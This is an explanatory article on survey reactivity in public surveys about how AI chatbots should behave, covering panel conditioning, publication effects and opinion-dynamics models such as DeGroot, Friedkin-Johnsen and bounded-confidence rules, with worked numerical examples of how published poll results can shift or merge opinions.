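# Survey Reactivity in Public Value Surveys for AI: Models, Evidence and Survey Design

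## How a survey can change the values it measures

Survey reactivity occurs when a survey changes people's opinions or answers, either by asking them questions or by showing them what others answered. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers and civic organisations now ask people what they value in order to decide how an AI system should behave, a practice called value elicitation. In *Surveys Considered Harmful*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys on AI and noted that such surveys already influence the strategies and future products of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Some organisations repeat their surveys in rounds called waves. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a civic research organisation, surveys a global sample every other month, and its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven waves with more than 6,000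 people in 70 countries.

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people about what its chatbot should do when a user asks whether assisted dying should be legal. Respondents answer on a scale from 0 (the chatbot should never give a view of its own) to 100 (it should always give one), and the average is 60. The developer publishes the figure, adjusts the model so that it offers a view somewhat more readily, and asks again two months later. This time the average is 64. Whether the developer should adjust the model again depends on what caused the four-point rise.

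### Where the four points could come from

A court case or a new law between the two waves may have shifted opinion, even among people who never heard of the survey. In that case, 64 is the more current figure.

Survey results can also differ because of chance or wording. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the averages of two independent random samples of 1,000 people will differ by up to about 2.2 points in 95 comparisons out of 100, even if nobody has changed their mind. A four-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce. But this calculation assumes ideal samples and an identical questionnaire, and real surveys can differ by more. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women was 1 per cent in one set of results and 6 per cent in another.

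Surveying the same people repeatedly has its own sampling problem, because some of them will drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study based on yearly interviews about AI in museums, began with 23 participants and ended with 19. The only two collection researchers left before the third wave, and one of them had been among the strongest critics of AI. Resistance to AI appeared to soften in the later waves, and the authors acknowledge that these departures may have contributed.

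Panel conditioning is the part of reactivity that comes from having been interviewed before. Pew Research Center (2021) illustrates it with Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. At the time, 41 per cent of American adults could not name the Speaker, and more than 10 per cent said they had never heard Pelosi's name. If an interviewer asks such people whether they approve of how Pelosi is handling the job, some may look her up and arrive at the next interview with an opinion they would not otherwise have had. The museum study reports a similar risk in its yearly interviews about AI, which may have led participants to pay more attention to AI or to rehearse a story of personal growth for the interviewer. The study did not measure whether this happened.

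This worry is nearly as old as the panel method. The encyclopedia article *Panel Studies* credits the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and a colleague, Fiske, with the first systematic statement of the method, in 1938. Two years later, in *"Panel" Studies*, Lazarsfeld (1940) asked whether repeated interviews in themselves influence what respondents think. According to Struminskaya and Bosnjak, in *Panel Conditioning*, he distinguished issues that already concern a respondent from other issues. That distinction matters for surveys about AI because many people have views on assisted dying, but probably far fewer had a view on what a chatbot should say about it before somebody asked them.

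The publication effect is the part of reactivity that comes from seeing or hearing what others answered. Someone who reads that the average answer is 60 may move towards it or react against it. Unlike panel conditioning, this effect can reach people who have never been surveyed, so the developer cannot avoid it by recruiting respondents who took no part in earlier waves. *The impact of panel composition and topic on stakeholder perspectives* reports how often people revised their answers in online expert and patient panels on maternal and child health. Participants saw charts of one another's first answers, discussed them and then answered again, changing 55 per cent of the 1,491 answers that they gave twice. That figure also includes changes due to the discussion and to ordinary variation in people's answers, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a published average alone.

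A survey can also change values indirectly, through the chatbot it helps shape. After the first wave, the developer made the chatbot voice opinions more readily, and people, including future respondents, have been talking to it for two months. They may have grown used to a chatbot with views, or its views may have persuaded them. CIP reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives and that two-thirds use AI for emotional support monthly. These figures make such influence plausible, but neither measures it. It is best counted separately from reactivity, because it comes from using the chatbot rather than from taking the survey.

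### Changed opinions and changed reports

A respondent who answers differently the second time may have changed their views, or may hold the same views but report them differently. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* includes both in its definition of panel conditioning, which refers to changes in "true or reported behavior". Either kind of change can mislead researchers. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) warned in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* that even if only the quality of people's responses changes, researchers may see change where there was none or misjudge its size.

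Respondents' reports change for several reasons. Experienced respondents learn shortcuts. NORC, a survey research organisation, describes panellists who learn which questions lead to follow-ups and answer "no" to avoid the follow-ups. Some respondents find that their honest answer looks bad and shift it towards one they consider respectable. *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (Halpern-Manners, 2013) adds influences that may improve the data, such as growing trust in the interviewer and a better understanding of how surveys work.

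The same dissertation shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of change apart. Halpern-Manners compared people being interviewed for the second time with people being interviewed for the first time in the 2008 wave of the General Social Survey, a large American survey of social attitudes. Among first-time respondents, 7.9 per cent refused to give information about their telephone, compared with 1.2 per cent of returning respondents. That looks like only a change in willingness to answer. But 53.5 per cent of returning respondents said that public assistance for Black Americans was at about the right level, compared with 43.6 per cent of first-time respondents. The first interview may have made people think about the issue and come to accept the status quo, or they may have learned that the middle option is a safe answer, and the percentages fit both explanations.

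Researchers can sometimes separate a survey's effect on what people do from its effect on what they report. Bach and Eckman did this with administrative labour-market data, which do not depend on what respondents say. Value surveys have no such check because no register records what people value.

A change in the number of "don't know" answers can move an average even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that in the first wave 200 of the developer's 1,000 respondents had said "don't know" and the other 800 had averaged 60. In the second wave, 150 of those 200 pick the midpoint of the scale to get the question over with, and everyone else repeats their answer. The average among those who answer falls to 58.4. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* (Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel, 2013) found that novice respondents said "don't know" significantly more often than trained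 ones, but it found no systematic evidence that conditioning had shifted the preferences people did state. That is reassuring, though the study's questions did not concern the conduct of AI systems.

Misreading such a shift leads an academic to publish a mistaken trend and a developer to change how a product treats its users. If the extra four points reflect only a change in how respondents report the same opinions, adjusting the chatbot again moves it away from what they want. If returning respondents have instead become more candid, 60 was wrong and 64 is the better guide. Even a real change of opinion does not clearly justify an adjustment if the interviews caused it. *Panel Bias from Attrition and Conditioning* (Clinton, 2001) described the danger as one of "creating unrepresentative panelists". Here, the developer recruited 1,000 people to represent the public, and questioning them has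 made them unlike the public.

Survey reactivity matters more when survey answers become a standard for judging models. Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that the organisation uses the perspectives it gathers as "ground truth for model evaluations". In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) caution against giving results this much authority when they feed into political decisions. They argue that AI-generated summaries of collective opinion should guide public discussion rather than serve as binding decisions.

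### Reactivity as a comparison

Reactivity is the average answer with the survey minus the average answer the same population would have given on the same date without it. In the developer's case, the average with the survey is 64, ignoring sampling error. Reactivity is one point if the average would have risen from 60 to 63 without the survey, and six points if it would have fallen to 58. Two identical results in a row don't rule out reactivity, since a survey effect can cancel a real decline. Both situations must also contain the same chatbot, or the difference will include the effect of the adjusted model.

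Researchers can't observe how people would answer without a survey, because somebody has to ask. The usual baseline is therefore how they would answer if surveyed for the first time. Struminskaya and Bosnjak define panel conditioning against this baseline, using the same respondents. For the publication effect, the baseline must also assume that respondents haven't seen the earlier results. It still leaves out any immediate effect of the first question. Quinn McNemar's *Opinion-Attitude Methodology* (1946) pointed out that if an opinion is the verbal expression of an attitude, a pollster may be measuring something that did not exist before it was measured.

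Scholars still disagree about how often that happens. In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) contrast theories that people construct their responses during the interview with theories that they hold real and stable opinions. Revel and Pénigaud go further for groups, arguing that no collective will exists independently of the procedure that represents it. Researchers who accept this view can still measure reactivity if their baseline is a stated procedure, such as a specific wording put to first-time respondents, rather than an underlying opinion unaffected by the survey.

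Nobody can observe the second average directly, because the same person cannot be both interviewed and not interviewed. A fresh sample is the natural substitute. If the developer surveys 1,000 new respondents alongside the 1,000 returning ones, the difference between the two groups' averages estimates panel conditioning, provided that the groups are otherwise comparable. This difference does not measure the publication effect, since people in both groups may have read that the average was 60.

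Dropout weakens even this comparison. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, considered a panel in which 80 per cent of people return, answers follow a bell curve and the reasons for leaving are unknown. A fresh sample can then only narrow the average effect on those who stayed to a range 0.70 standard deviations wide, unless the researcher assumes something about the leavers or the form of the effect. With the developer's standard deviation of 25, that range is 17.5 points wide, while the shift to be explained is four points.

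Adding waves does not remove the need for assumptions. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, treats the average answer as the sum of the effects of the date, the recruitment group and earlier interviews. Suppose a panel recruits a new group at every wave, loses nobody and records an average of 60 in every group every time. All three effects may be zero. Or public opinion may be falling by one point per wave, while each further interview adds one point and each new group leans one point higher than the group before it. Both explanations produce the same averages, so only outside knowledge, for instance that successive groups of recruits are alike, can rule one of them out.

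### What an opinion-dynamics model is

Researchers can compute both averages in a model, but not in a survey. An opinion-dynamics model represents each person's opinion as a number, here from 0 to 100. A network records who listens to whom, and an update rule determines how each person's number changes after they hear the others.

An example with three people shows how opinions can change through social influence alone. Ana's opinion starts at 20, Ben's at 50 and Carla's at 80. Ana listens to Ben, Ben listens to both of the others, and Carla listens to nobody. In each round, Ana and Ben move halfway from their own opinion to the average opinion of the people they listen to. After one round, Ana is at 35 and the other two haven't moved, so the group's average has risen from 50 to 55 without any outside information. Because Carla never changes her opinion, Ana and Ben both approach 80 over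 many rounds.

Suppose a pollster now publishes the group's average before each round. All three people give it a fifth of the weight in their next opinion, and the old rule determines the rest. Carla, who previously listened to nobody, reads that the average is 50 and moves from 80 to 74. Over many rounds, the group settles at about 61 instead of 80, so the long-run reactivity is about −19 points. This result depends on the weight, which is invented for this example. With a weight of a tenth, the group would settle at about 67.

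## Modelling a published average when everyone listens to it

Ana, Ben and Carla follow the DeGroot model, in which each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the opinions they hear. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace it to the social psychologist French, who used a special case to study power in groups, and to DeGroot, who proposed the general version in 1974 as a way for experts to pool probability estimates. The model is far simpler than real public opinion, so one can add a poll to it and work out the consequences exactly.

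### Adding a poll to the DeGroot model

Let xᵢ(t) be person i's opinion after t rounds, and Wᵢⱼ the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. In the DeGroot model,

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. For example, Ben gives his own opinion a weight of 1/2 and Ana's and Carla's opinions 1/4 each.

Let p(t) be the average that the pollster publishes before each round. Person j counts in it with a survey weight qⱼ, and the survey weights also add up to 1. If everyone gives the published figure the same share β of their next opinion (the poll weight), the rule becomes

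xᵢ(t+1) = (1−β) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + β p(t), where p(t) = Σⱼ qⱼ xⱼ(t).

One round is one wave of the survey, so W covers everything people hear from one another between two publications. The rule models only the effect of publishing the result, not the effect of being interviewed. It also assumes that everyone sees the result and trusts it equally. The values of β in the examples are illustrative, not measured.

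### Whose first opinions count in the end

Substituting the formula for p(t) into the rule gives another DeGroot model, in which person i gives person j the weight (1−β)Wᵢⱼ + βqⱼ. If β is above zero, everyone, even Carla, now gives some weight to each person who counts in the survey, so all opinions approach a single number. Without a poll, two groups that never hear each other can disagree forever, and two people who adopt each other's opinion will keep swapping.

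The number on which everyone settles is a weighted average of their first opinions. Let πᵢ be the weight of person i's first opinion. The process ends at the same number whether one starts from the first opinions or from the opinions one round later, so the weights must satisfy

πᵀ = (1−β) πᵀW + β qᵀ.

Here π and q are columns of weights, W is the table of all the Wᵢⱼ, and the raised T turns a column into a row. Solving for π gives

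πᵀ = β qᵀ (I − (1−β)W)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1.

A random walk through the network gives the same weights. The walk starts at a person drawn at random according to the survey weights. At each person, it stops with probability β and otherwise moves to someone that person listens to, chosen with the probabilities in W. The chance that it ends at person i is πᵢ. With equal survey weights, this is PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages. Proskurnikov and Tempo give 0.15 as Google's value for β.

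For Ana, Ben and Carla, with β = 0.2 and equal survey weights, the formula gives weights of 4/21, 5/21 and 12/21. The poll reduces the weight of Carla's first opinion from 1 to about 0.57, so the group settles at about 61 instead of 80.

When β is small, the people whom others listen to usually have the most influence on the final opinion, but when β is close to 1, the survey weights largely determine it. Divided populations are an exception. Suppose that a fifth of the public are heavy chatbot users whose opinions all stand at 90, that everyone else stands at 40, and that the two groups never talk to each other. The true average is 50, but the survey draws two-fifths of its sample from the heavy users, so it publishes 60. However small β is, everyone ends up at 60, and β affects only how long this takes. The survey publishes 60 at every wave, which is ten points too high at the start and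 correct at the end, so comparing the waves would not reveal that opinions had changed.

### A steady mean can hide converging opinions

Suppose everyone receives as much weight as they give, so that the weights placed on each person's opinion, including their own, also add up to 1. This makes W doubly stochastic. Conversation then leaves the population mean unchanged, because each person's opinion counts exactly once in the total. If the poll is accurate and weights everyone equally, it publishes that same mean. The new mean is therefore (1−β) times the old mean plus β times the old mean, which equals the old mean.

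Individuals' views can move even when the published average doesn't. If two equal groups that never talk to each other start at 20 and 80, with β = 0.1, they stand at 23 and 77 after one wave. The survey publishes 50 every time, but after seven waves the gap between the groups has shrunk from 60 points to about 29.

Everyone hears the same published figure, so it cancels out of the difference between any two people's updates. After t waves, the poll has narrowed the gap between them to exactly (1−β)ᵗ times what it would have been by then without a poll, even if the published figure is wrong. At β = 0.05, the poll by itself halves every gap in about 13 or 14 waves, or a little over two years with a wave every other month.

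The same result has a standard form in terms of eigenvalues, the factors by which particular patterns of difference shrink in each round. *A Note on the Eigenvalues of the Google Matrix* (Eldén, 2003) proves that adding a term like the poll multiplies every eigenvalue except the leading 1 by a constant, here 1−β. A population split into two groups that never talk has a second eigenvalue of 1, so the difference between the groups never shrinks. The poll changes that second eigenvalue to 1−β.

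Whether people have become less polarised depends on the measure. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) studies measures that ignore the size of differences and capture only how clearly people fall into groups. When the DeGroot model was run on several networks, including Facebook networks from New York University and Stanford, the standard deviation of opinions fell, but the share of a person's contacts on their side of the mean rose. If everyone gave a published average the same weight, the standard deviation would fall faster but the share would rise as before, because shrinking all gaps by the same factor moves nobody across the mean. A developer would therefore see this effect of publication by tracking the standard deviation, but miss it by counting people on each side of the mean.

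### When a poll protects an average

Few people receive exactly as much weight as they give. Musco and colleagues note that when people weigh all their contacts equally, opinions in the DeGroot model converge to an average in which each person counts in proportion to their number of contacts. If well-connected people hold different opinions from the rest, the mean moves towards them even without a poll, and a poll can limit this shift.

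In an extreme case, everyone copies one admired person, whose opinion is 80, while the population mean is 50. Without a poll, everyone's opinion is 80 after one round. With an accurate, equally weighted poll and β = 0.1, everyone takes nine-tenths of their next opinion from the admired person and one-tenth from the published 50, which gives 77. The next published average is also 77, so opinions stop changing.

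The average rose from 50 to 77 between the two surveys. The other influence raised it by 30 points and publication lowered it by three, but anyone who saw only the two surveys might blame publication for the rise. The protection also depends on timing. If the pollster had first published one round later, everyone would already have been at 80, and publication would have helped keep them there.

Three points is modest protection. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves that when people form opinions about a true value by averaging, a large society finds the truth only if the influence of its most influential member approaches zero as the society grows. Here the poll reduces that influence only from 1 to about 0.9. The original average may not deserve protection anyway, since the admired person may have had a good argument.

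### A poll that is always two points too high

Suppose the published figure always exceeds the true mean by b points, perhaps because the question's wording biases the answers. In the DeGroot model with a doubly stochastic W, conversation doesn't change the mean, and the poll raises it by βb at every wave. With b = 2 and β = 0.05, that is 0.1 points per wave. The drift never stops in the model, because each new poll is again two points above the current mean, though on a real scale it would have to stop at 100. After 40 waves, or almost seven years of surveys every other month, the mean has risen four points, as much as the rise in the developer's survey on assisted dying.

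Chance errors do much less harm because they tend to cancel. With a standard deviation of 25 and a fresh random sample of 1,000 at each wave, a published average typically differs from the true average by about 0.8 points. Over the same 40 waves, these errors would typically move the mean by about a quarter of a point.

Banerjee and Compte (2023) show in *Consensus and Disagreement* that, in the DeGroot model, a persistent error in what just one person hears is enough to make everyone's opinions drift without limit. The error raises that person's opinion above the others', the others catch up, and the error raises it again.

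Most people presumably remember what they used to think, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model takes this into account. It holds each person back by their first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = a[(1−β) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + β p(t)] + (1−a) xᵢ(0).

A person's openness, a, is the share of each update that comes from others. At a = 1 the rule reduces to the DeGroot model, and at a = 0 opinions never change. *Modeling and Control of Sustainable Transitions through Opinion-Behavior Coupling in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) extends the Friedkin-Johnsen model in a similar way, except that people respond to how many others have adopted a behaviour instead of to a poll.

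Let d be the distance the mean has moved from its first value. With the same constant error and a doubly stochastic W, each wave turns d into a(d + βb), so the mean stops moving when

d = aβb/(1−a).

With a = 0.8 and the other numbers as before, the final shift is 0.4 points, and two-thirds of it occurs in the first five waves. In the DeGroot model, the shift passes 0.4 points after four waves and keeps growing. At a = 0.95, the final shift is 1.9 points, nearly as large as the poll error, so openness is as important to know as the size of that error.

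Anchoring also has to be widespread. Banerjee and Compte prove that one anchored person is enough to stop the drift, but it may stop far too late. If 1,000 people all listened to one another equally and only one were anchored, with a = 0.8, the drift would end 500 points above that person's first opinion, on a 100-point scale. If a tenth of the population were anchored to the same degree, it would end about five points above that tenth's average first opinion, and the first opinions of the other nine-tenths would not affect where it ended.

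There are reasons to think that people anchor on their first opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen model in small and medium-sized groups, although a country reading a published average is a different setting. Banerjee and Compte offer a motive, which is that people who hear one another imperfectly and want to get close to the truth do better if they keep some weight on their first opinions. This motive is less clear for questions of value, where people may not agree that there is a truth to get close to.

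Anchoring can have the same effect on the average as a poll. If everyone copies the person at 80 but keeps a tenth of their own first opinion, the mean ends at 77 without any poll. However, people's disagreements then shrink to a tenth of their original size, whereas with the poll they disappear.

### Tallies that update after every vote

Some online votes show the current score to each new voter. Lee and Kim (2018), in *Public opinion by a poll process*, modelled such a vote between two options, A and B. In effect, each voter adds k imaginary votes for the option they prefer to the score, and then votes for each option with a probability equal to its share of the enlarged score. A high k stands for a self-assured population. If a share f of the population prefers A, and A has n of the t votes so far, the next vote goes to A with probability

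(n + kf)/(t + k).

Suppose that 60 per cent of people would like the chatbot to give its own view (option A) and that k = 5. The first voter sees no score and votes as they please. If that vote is for A, the second vote has a 67 per cent chance of going to A, and if it is for B, the chance is 50 per cent. After 1,000 votes, one more vote changes the next voter's probability by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The first few voters therefore have more influence than anyone who arrives later, because they happened to vote early.

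Their influence persists even in a large electorate. Lee and Kim show that when many people vote, A's final share follows a beta distribution (unrelated to the poll weight β) with parameters n₀ + kf and t₀ − n₀ + k(1−f), where t₀ is the number of votes on the board at the start and n₀ is how many of them are for A. If the board starts empty, as in the example, A receives 60 per cent on average over many repetitions of the vote. But single results have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, however many people take part, and B wins in 31 per cent of cases. With k = 100, B would win in about 2 per cent.

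When k is below about 1.7 in this example, the most likely results are near-unanimity for A and near-unanimity for B. Lee and Kim stress that this is herding, not polarisation, because any one vote ends with a single score and the underlying preferences are the same in both cases.

Votes already in the tally before the public starts voting can reverse the outcome. In a case that Lee and Kim work out, the entire population prefers A and k is 5, but the tally starts with ten votes for B, and B wins with a probability of 0.91. In the chatbot example, where only 60 per cent prefer A, two planted votes for B are enough to make B the more likely winner.

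In this model, preferences stay fixed and only the votes change, so a live tally could mislead a developer about values that the survey had not altered. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds a related effect on beliefs. When people form their views one after another and take earlier views at face value, the early views have undue influence on the eventual consensus. Both results depend on people seeing others' answers before they give their own. If a survey withholds its results until the wave has closed, early respondents have no such influence within that wave. *Reducing complexity of multiagent systems with symmetry breaking* (2017) models this arrangement, with polls on set dates whose results then bias each voter's thinking.

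### What the linear models cannot produce

In both the DeGroot and the Friedkin-Johnsen model, every new opinion is an average of existing ones. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) states formally that, as a result, no opinion can leave the range of the initial opinions. An accurate poll average also lies within that range, so publishing it cannot make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. If a repeated survey found anyone more extreme than that, the explanation would have to lie outside these models, such as news from elsewhere or an error in the poll.

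The more serious gap is in explaining lasting disagreement. Proskurnikov and Tempo recount that in 1964 the psychologist Abelson noticed that a very broad class of models ends in universal agreement, and asked "what on earth one must assume" to get two lasting camps. A poll makes this problem worse. Without one, the DeGroot model can keep two camps apart if they never listen to each other, or if each has a member whose opinion never changes. If everyone gives some weight to the same published figure, the camps merge even in these cases.

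Anchoring preserves separate camps. If the two groups again start at 20 and 80 with β = 0.1, but now have an openness of 0.8, they settle at about 29 and 71, so the poll permanently removes about 17 of the 60 points between them. The camps survive only because they existed at the start, since the model cannot create them in a population that began close together.

These models also assume that no one reacts against a published result. *DeGroot-based opinion formation under a global steering mechanism* (Conjeaud, Lorenz-Spreen and Kalogeratos, 2022) drops that assumption. In its model, people still average their neighbours' opinions, but they also respond to a summary of how many people are speaking out, such as a poll or press coverage. Some respond positively and others negatively. Conjeaud and colleagues prove that this rules out consensus, and that without conversation the two groups would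 move apart indefinitely. They fitted the model to the use of #MeToo, #BlackLivesMatter and the Ukrainian flag emoji on Twitter. A version with stubborn people but no response to the summary fitted poorly. This is only weak evidence that people react against published opinion, since the frequency of a hashtag reflects how much attention a topic gets as well as what people think of it.

The linear models have no tipping points either. Doubling the poll error doubles the shift it causes, and a slightly larger β makes that shift slightly larger. In *Phase transitions in voting simulated by an intelligent Ising model* (2025), a growing poll lead strengthens the influence of people's neighbours, and a divided electorate can then swing abruptly to one side. If real publics behave like that, a survey with no visible effect for several waves may still have a large one later.

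Perhaps the least plausible feature of the linear rule is that people move most when the published average is furthest from their own view. With β = 0.1 and ignoring conversation, a published average of 50 moves someone at 45 by half a point and someone at 0 by five points. Yet the person at 0 may well dismiss the figure altogether. Bounded-confidence models allow for this by letting people ignore opinions too far from their own. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists these models among the explanations for lasting fragmentation.

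## Modelling polls when people ignore distant opinions

In bounded-confidence models, people are influenced only by opinions within a set distance of their own, called the confidence bound, ε. If ε is 25 points, someone at 45 takes account of everyone between 20 and 70 and ignores the rest. With this cut-off, separate camps can last, and an accurate poll can shift the average it reports.

### Two rules for conversation

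Separate groups of researchers presented the two standard models in 2000, and *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) reviews both. In each model, people ignore opinions that differ from their own by more than a cut-off, but the models differ in who talks to whom.

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, everyone updates at once. Each person finds all the people whose opinions lie within ε of their own, counts themselves among them, and adopts the group's average. If Nᵢ(t) is that group and nᵢ(t) is its size, the new opinion is

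xᵢ(t+1) = mᵢ(t), where mᵢ(t) = (1/nᵢ(t)) Σⱼ xⱼ(t), with the sum running over everyone in Nᵢ(t).

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, people meet in random pairs, one pair at a time. If the two opinions differ by no more than ε, both people move to the midpoint; otherwise, neither moves. In a common variant, people move only part of the way to the midpoint, which in the basic model mainly slows the process.

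The two rules differ in whether conversation alone can change the average opinion, which matters to anyone tracking it. Deffuant-Weisbuch conversation preserves the population mean as long as everyone has the same ε, because two people who move to their midpoint keep the same sum. The Hegselmann-Krause rule generally doesn't preserve the mean. Suppose three people are at 20, one is at 40 and one is at 60, with ε = 25. The three at 20 average their opinions with the person at 40 and move to 25. The person at 40 averages everyone's opinions and moves to 32, and the person at 60 averages with only the person at 40 and moves to 50. The mean falls from 32 to 31.4 without any poll or news. Lorenz notes that this rule preserves the mean only if opinions start out symmetric around it.

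### How many camps form without a poll

Most results concern a population whose opinions start evenly spread over the scale. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, everyone then ends up in one camp if ε is at least 50 points on a scale of 100. Below 50, small groups remain near the two ends while nearly everyone else gathers in the middle. At about 27, the central camp splits in two. More camps appear as ε shrinks further, and the number of large ones is roughly 50/ε, rounded down, which gives two at ε = 25, five at ε = 10 and ten at ε = 5.

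Consensus forms more easily in the Hegselmann-Krause model, where Lorenz finds it from about ε = 19 upwards, with no leftover groups at the ends. The exact threshold depends on the set-up. Another calculation that Lorenz discusses gives 22, and simulations with 1,000 people who update one at a time give roughly 25. Lorenz also reports a range of lower values at which two camps form, and a range of still lower values at which everyone agrees, but only after a very long time.

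Some of these end states may take too long to matter for a survey. *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (Koglin, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proven bounds for the standard model. In the worst case, the number of rounds before opinions settle grows at least with the square of the number of people, and at most with the cube. A survey published six times a year would capture only the beginning of such a process.

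The starting opinions matter as much as ε. In an evenly spread population, ε = 25 is enough, or nearly enough, for Hegselmann-Krause conversation to produce consensus, because people in the middle connect the two ends. If everyone instead starts at either 20 or 80, nobody connects the two camps, and they never influence each other. Lorenz found that nearly every study had used an even spread, and listed the effect of other starting distributions as an open problem.

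### Adding a poll that people can ignore

A published result can join the conversation as one more voice, with a cut-off of its own. The poll range, ε_p, is the largest distance at which a published result still influences a person. If p(t) is the published figure and β the poll weight, the Hegselmann-Krause rule becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = (1−β) mᵢ(t) + β p(t) if p(t) lies within ε_p of xᵢ(t),

xᵢ(t+1) = mᵢ(t) otherwise.

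The poll range can be wider than ε, since a figure for the whole public may carry more authority than one stranger's view. It can also be narrower, for instance where people distrust pollsters. Experiments are needed to test whether people have such cut-offs at all. Modellers usually represent values the same way as opinions, as Starnini and colleagues note, so the rule can be used to model answers about how a chatbot should behave.

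The following examples use illustrative values that do not come from data: ε = 25, ε_p = 35 and β = 0.1. They assume one round of conversation between publications and, unless stated otherwise, a pollster who makes no errors.

### Equal camps that a published mean brings together

Half the population has an opinion of 20 and half has an opinion of 80. The camps are 60 points apart, far more than ε, so without a poll their opinions never change.

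The published mean of 50 is 30 points from each camp, which is within the poll range of both. At first the camps approach each other as they did in the linear model, with the gap shrinking by a tenth at every wave. The gap is 25.8 points after eight waves and 23.2 after nine, when the camps are close enough to influence each other directly. At the next wave everyone averages over the whole population and moves to 50.

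### Unequal camps and an accurate poll that moves the mean

Now 70 per cent of people are at 20 and 30 per cent are at 80, so the mean is 38. The majority are 18 points from the mean, close enough to take notice of it, so they move up towards it. The minority are 42 points away, so they ignore it and stay at 80.

| Waves since first publication | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Published mean |
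|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 38 |
| 3 | 25.2 | 80 | 41.7 |
| 6 | 30.0 | 80 | 45.0 |
| 9 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 45.0 |
| 13 | 37.8 | 61.7 | 45.0 |
| 14 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

At each wave, the mean changes by β times the share of people who heed the poll times the distance between their average opinion and the published figure. At the first wave that is 0.1 × 0.7 × 18, or about 1.3 points. After six waves the mean has reached 45, which is just within 35 points of the minority, and the minority starts to move down. From then on everyone heeds the poll, so the two camps' movements cancel out and the mean stays the same. After 13 waves the camps are close enough to influence each other, and they merge at 45.

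An accurate poll has moved the mean by seven points. In the linear model with equal influence, an accurate poll could not move it, because everyone responded. Here the people nearest to the published figure respond first. They are the majority, because a mean always lies closer to the larger of two camps. By ignoring the poll, the minority gains more influence over the result than its size alone would give it.

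The largest changes of opinion happen after the mean stops moving. A developer who saw only the averages would see a rise of just over one point per wave for six waves, followed by stability, and could conclude that public values had finished changing.

A narrower poll range can shift the mean further. If ε_p is 42 or more, both camps respond to the poll from the start and the mean stays at 38. If ε_p is between 18 and 42, only the majority responds at first, and the mean rises until it is within ε_p of the minority, at about 80 − ε_p. A range of 20 therefore moves the mean by about 22 points, three times as far as a range of 35. Below 18, nobody responds and the mean doesn't shift. The poll weight β mainly affects how fast opinions change. If β is 0.05, the minority starts to move after 13 waves instead of six, and the mean still ends near 45.

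With ε_p = 15, opinions do not change in either example. The equal camps are 30 points from the published mean, and the unequal ones are 18 and 42 points from it, so everybody ignores it. Both 50 and 38 are then fixed points, meaning published results that remain true after people have reacted to them. With ε_p = 35, 38 is not a fixed point, even though it is accurate on the day of publication.

An inaccurate poll would not necessarily shift the mean much more than an accurate one. Suppose the pollster reported the unequal camps as equally large and published their midpoint, 50. Both camps would be within range of that figure, so both would move, merging at about 46. This is eight points above the original mean, compared with seven for the accurate poll.

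Anchoring on first opinions makes a larger difference. With an openness of 0.8, the equal camps stop where they did in the Friedkin-Johnsen example, too far apart to influence each other. In the unequal population, the majority stops at about 26 and the mean settles at 42.5. The minority never moves because it is 37.5 points from the mean, so the poll shifts the mean by 4.5 points and leaves the camps apart.

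### What the pollster publishes

A pollster can publish something other than the mean. The table gives the final positions under each format for a population with 50 per cent at 20, 10 per cent at 53 and 40 per cent at 80, using the same ε, ε_p and β as before. The middle group is more than 25 points from both larger groups, so without a poll no group moves.

| Published result | Where people end up | Mean (47.3 at the start) |
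|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% at 20, 10% at 53, 40% at 80 | 47.3 |
| The mean | Everyone at 47 | 47.3 |
| The position of the largest camp | 60% at 24, 40% at 80 | 46.2 |
| The whole distribution | 60% at 29, 40% at 74 | 47.2 |
| For each reader, the position of the nearest large camp | 50% at 20, 50% at 76 | 47.8 |

Publishing the mean brings everyone together because it is within 35 points of all three groups and lies between the camps, so both sides can move towards it. Publishing the position of the largest camp doesn't move that camp's own members, and the position is too far away to influence people at 80. It does influence the middle group, which drifts down until it is close enough to be influenced by the majority itself, and then joins it.

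When the pollster publishes the whole distribution, the result depends on how people read it. If they react to its average, the effect is the same as publishing the mean. The table assumes instead that each person averages only the published answers within 35 points of their own. The large camps then respond to the middle group but not to each other. They move inwards a little, the middle group eventually joins the larger camp, and the movement stops. With only two camps, at 20 and 80, this format has no effect. It can merge two camps only if they are less than ε_p apart.

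Telling each person where the nearest large camp stands is the most divisive of these formats. The middle group hears about the camp at 80, which is 27 points away, and joins it within two waves, leaving an even split with nobody in the middle. A survey website that told visitors "people like you answered 80" would work in much the same way.

The mean is between 46 and 48 in all of these outcomes, although one format ends in full agreement and another in two equal groups whose opinions are 56 points apart.

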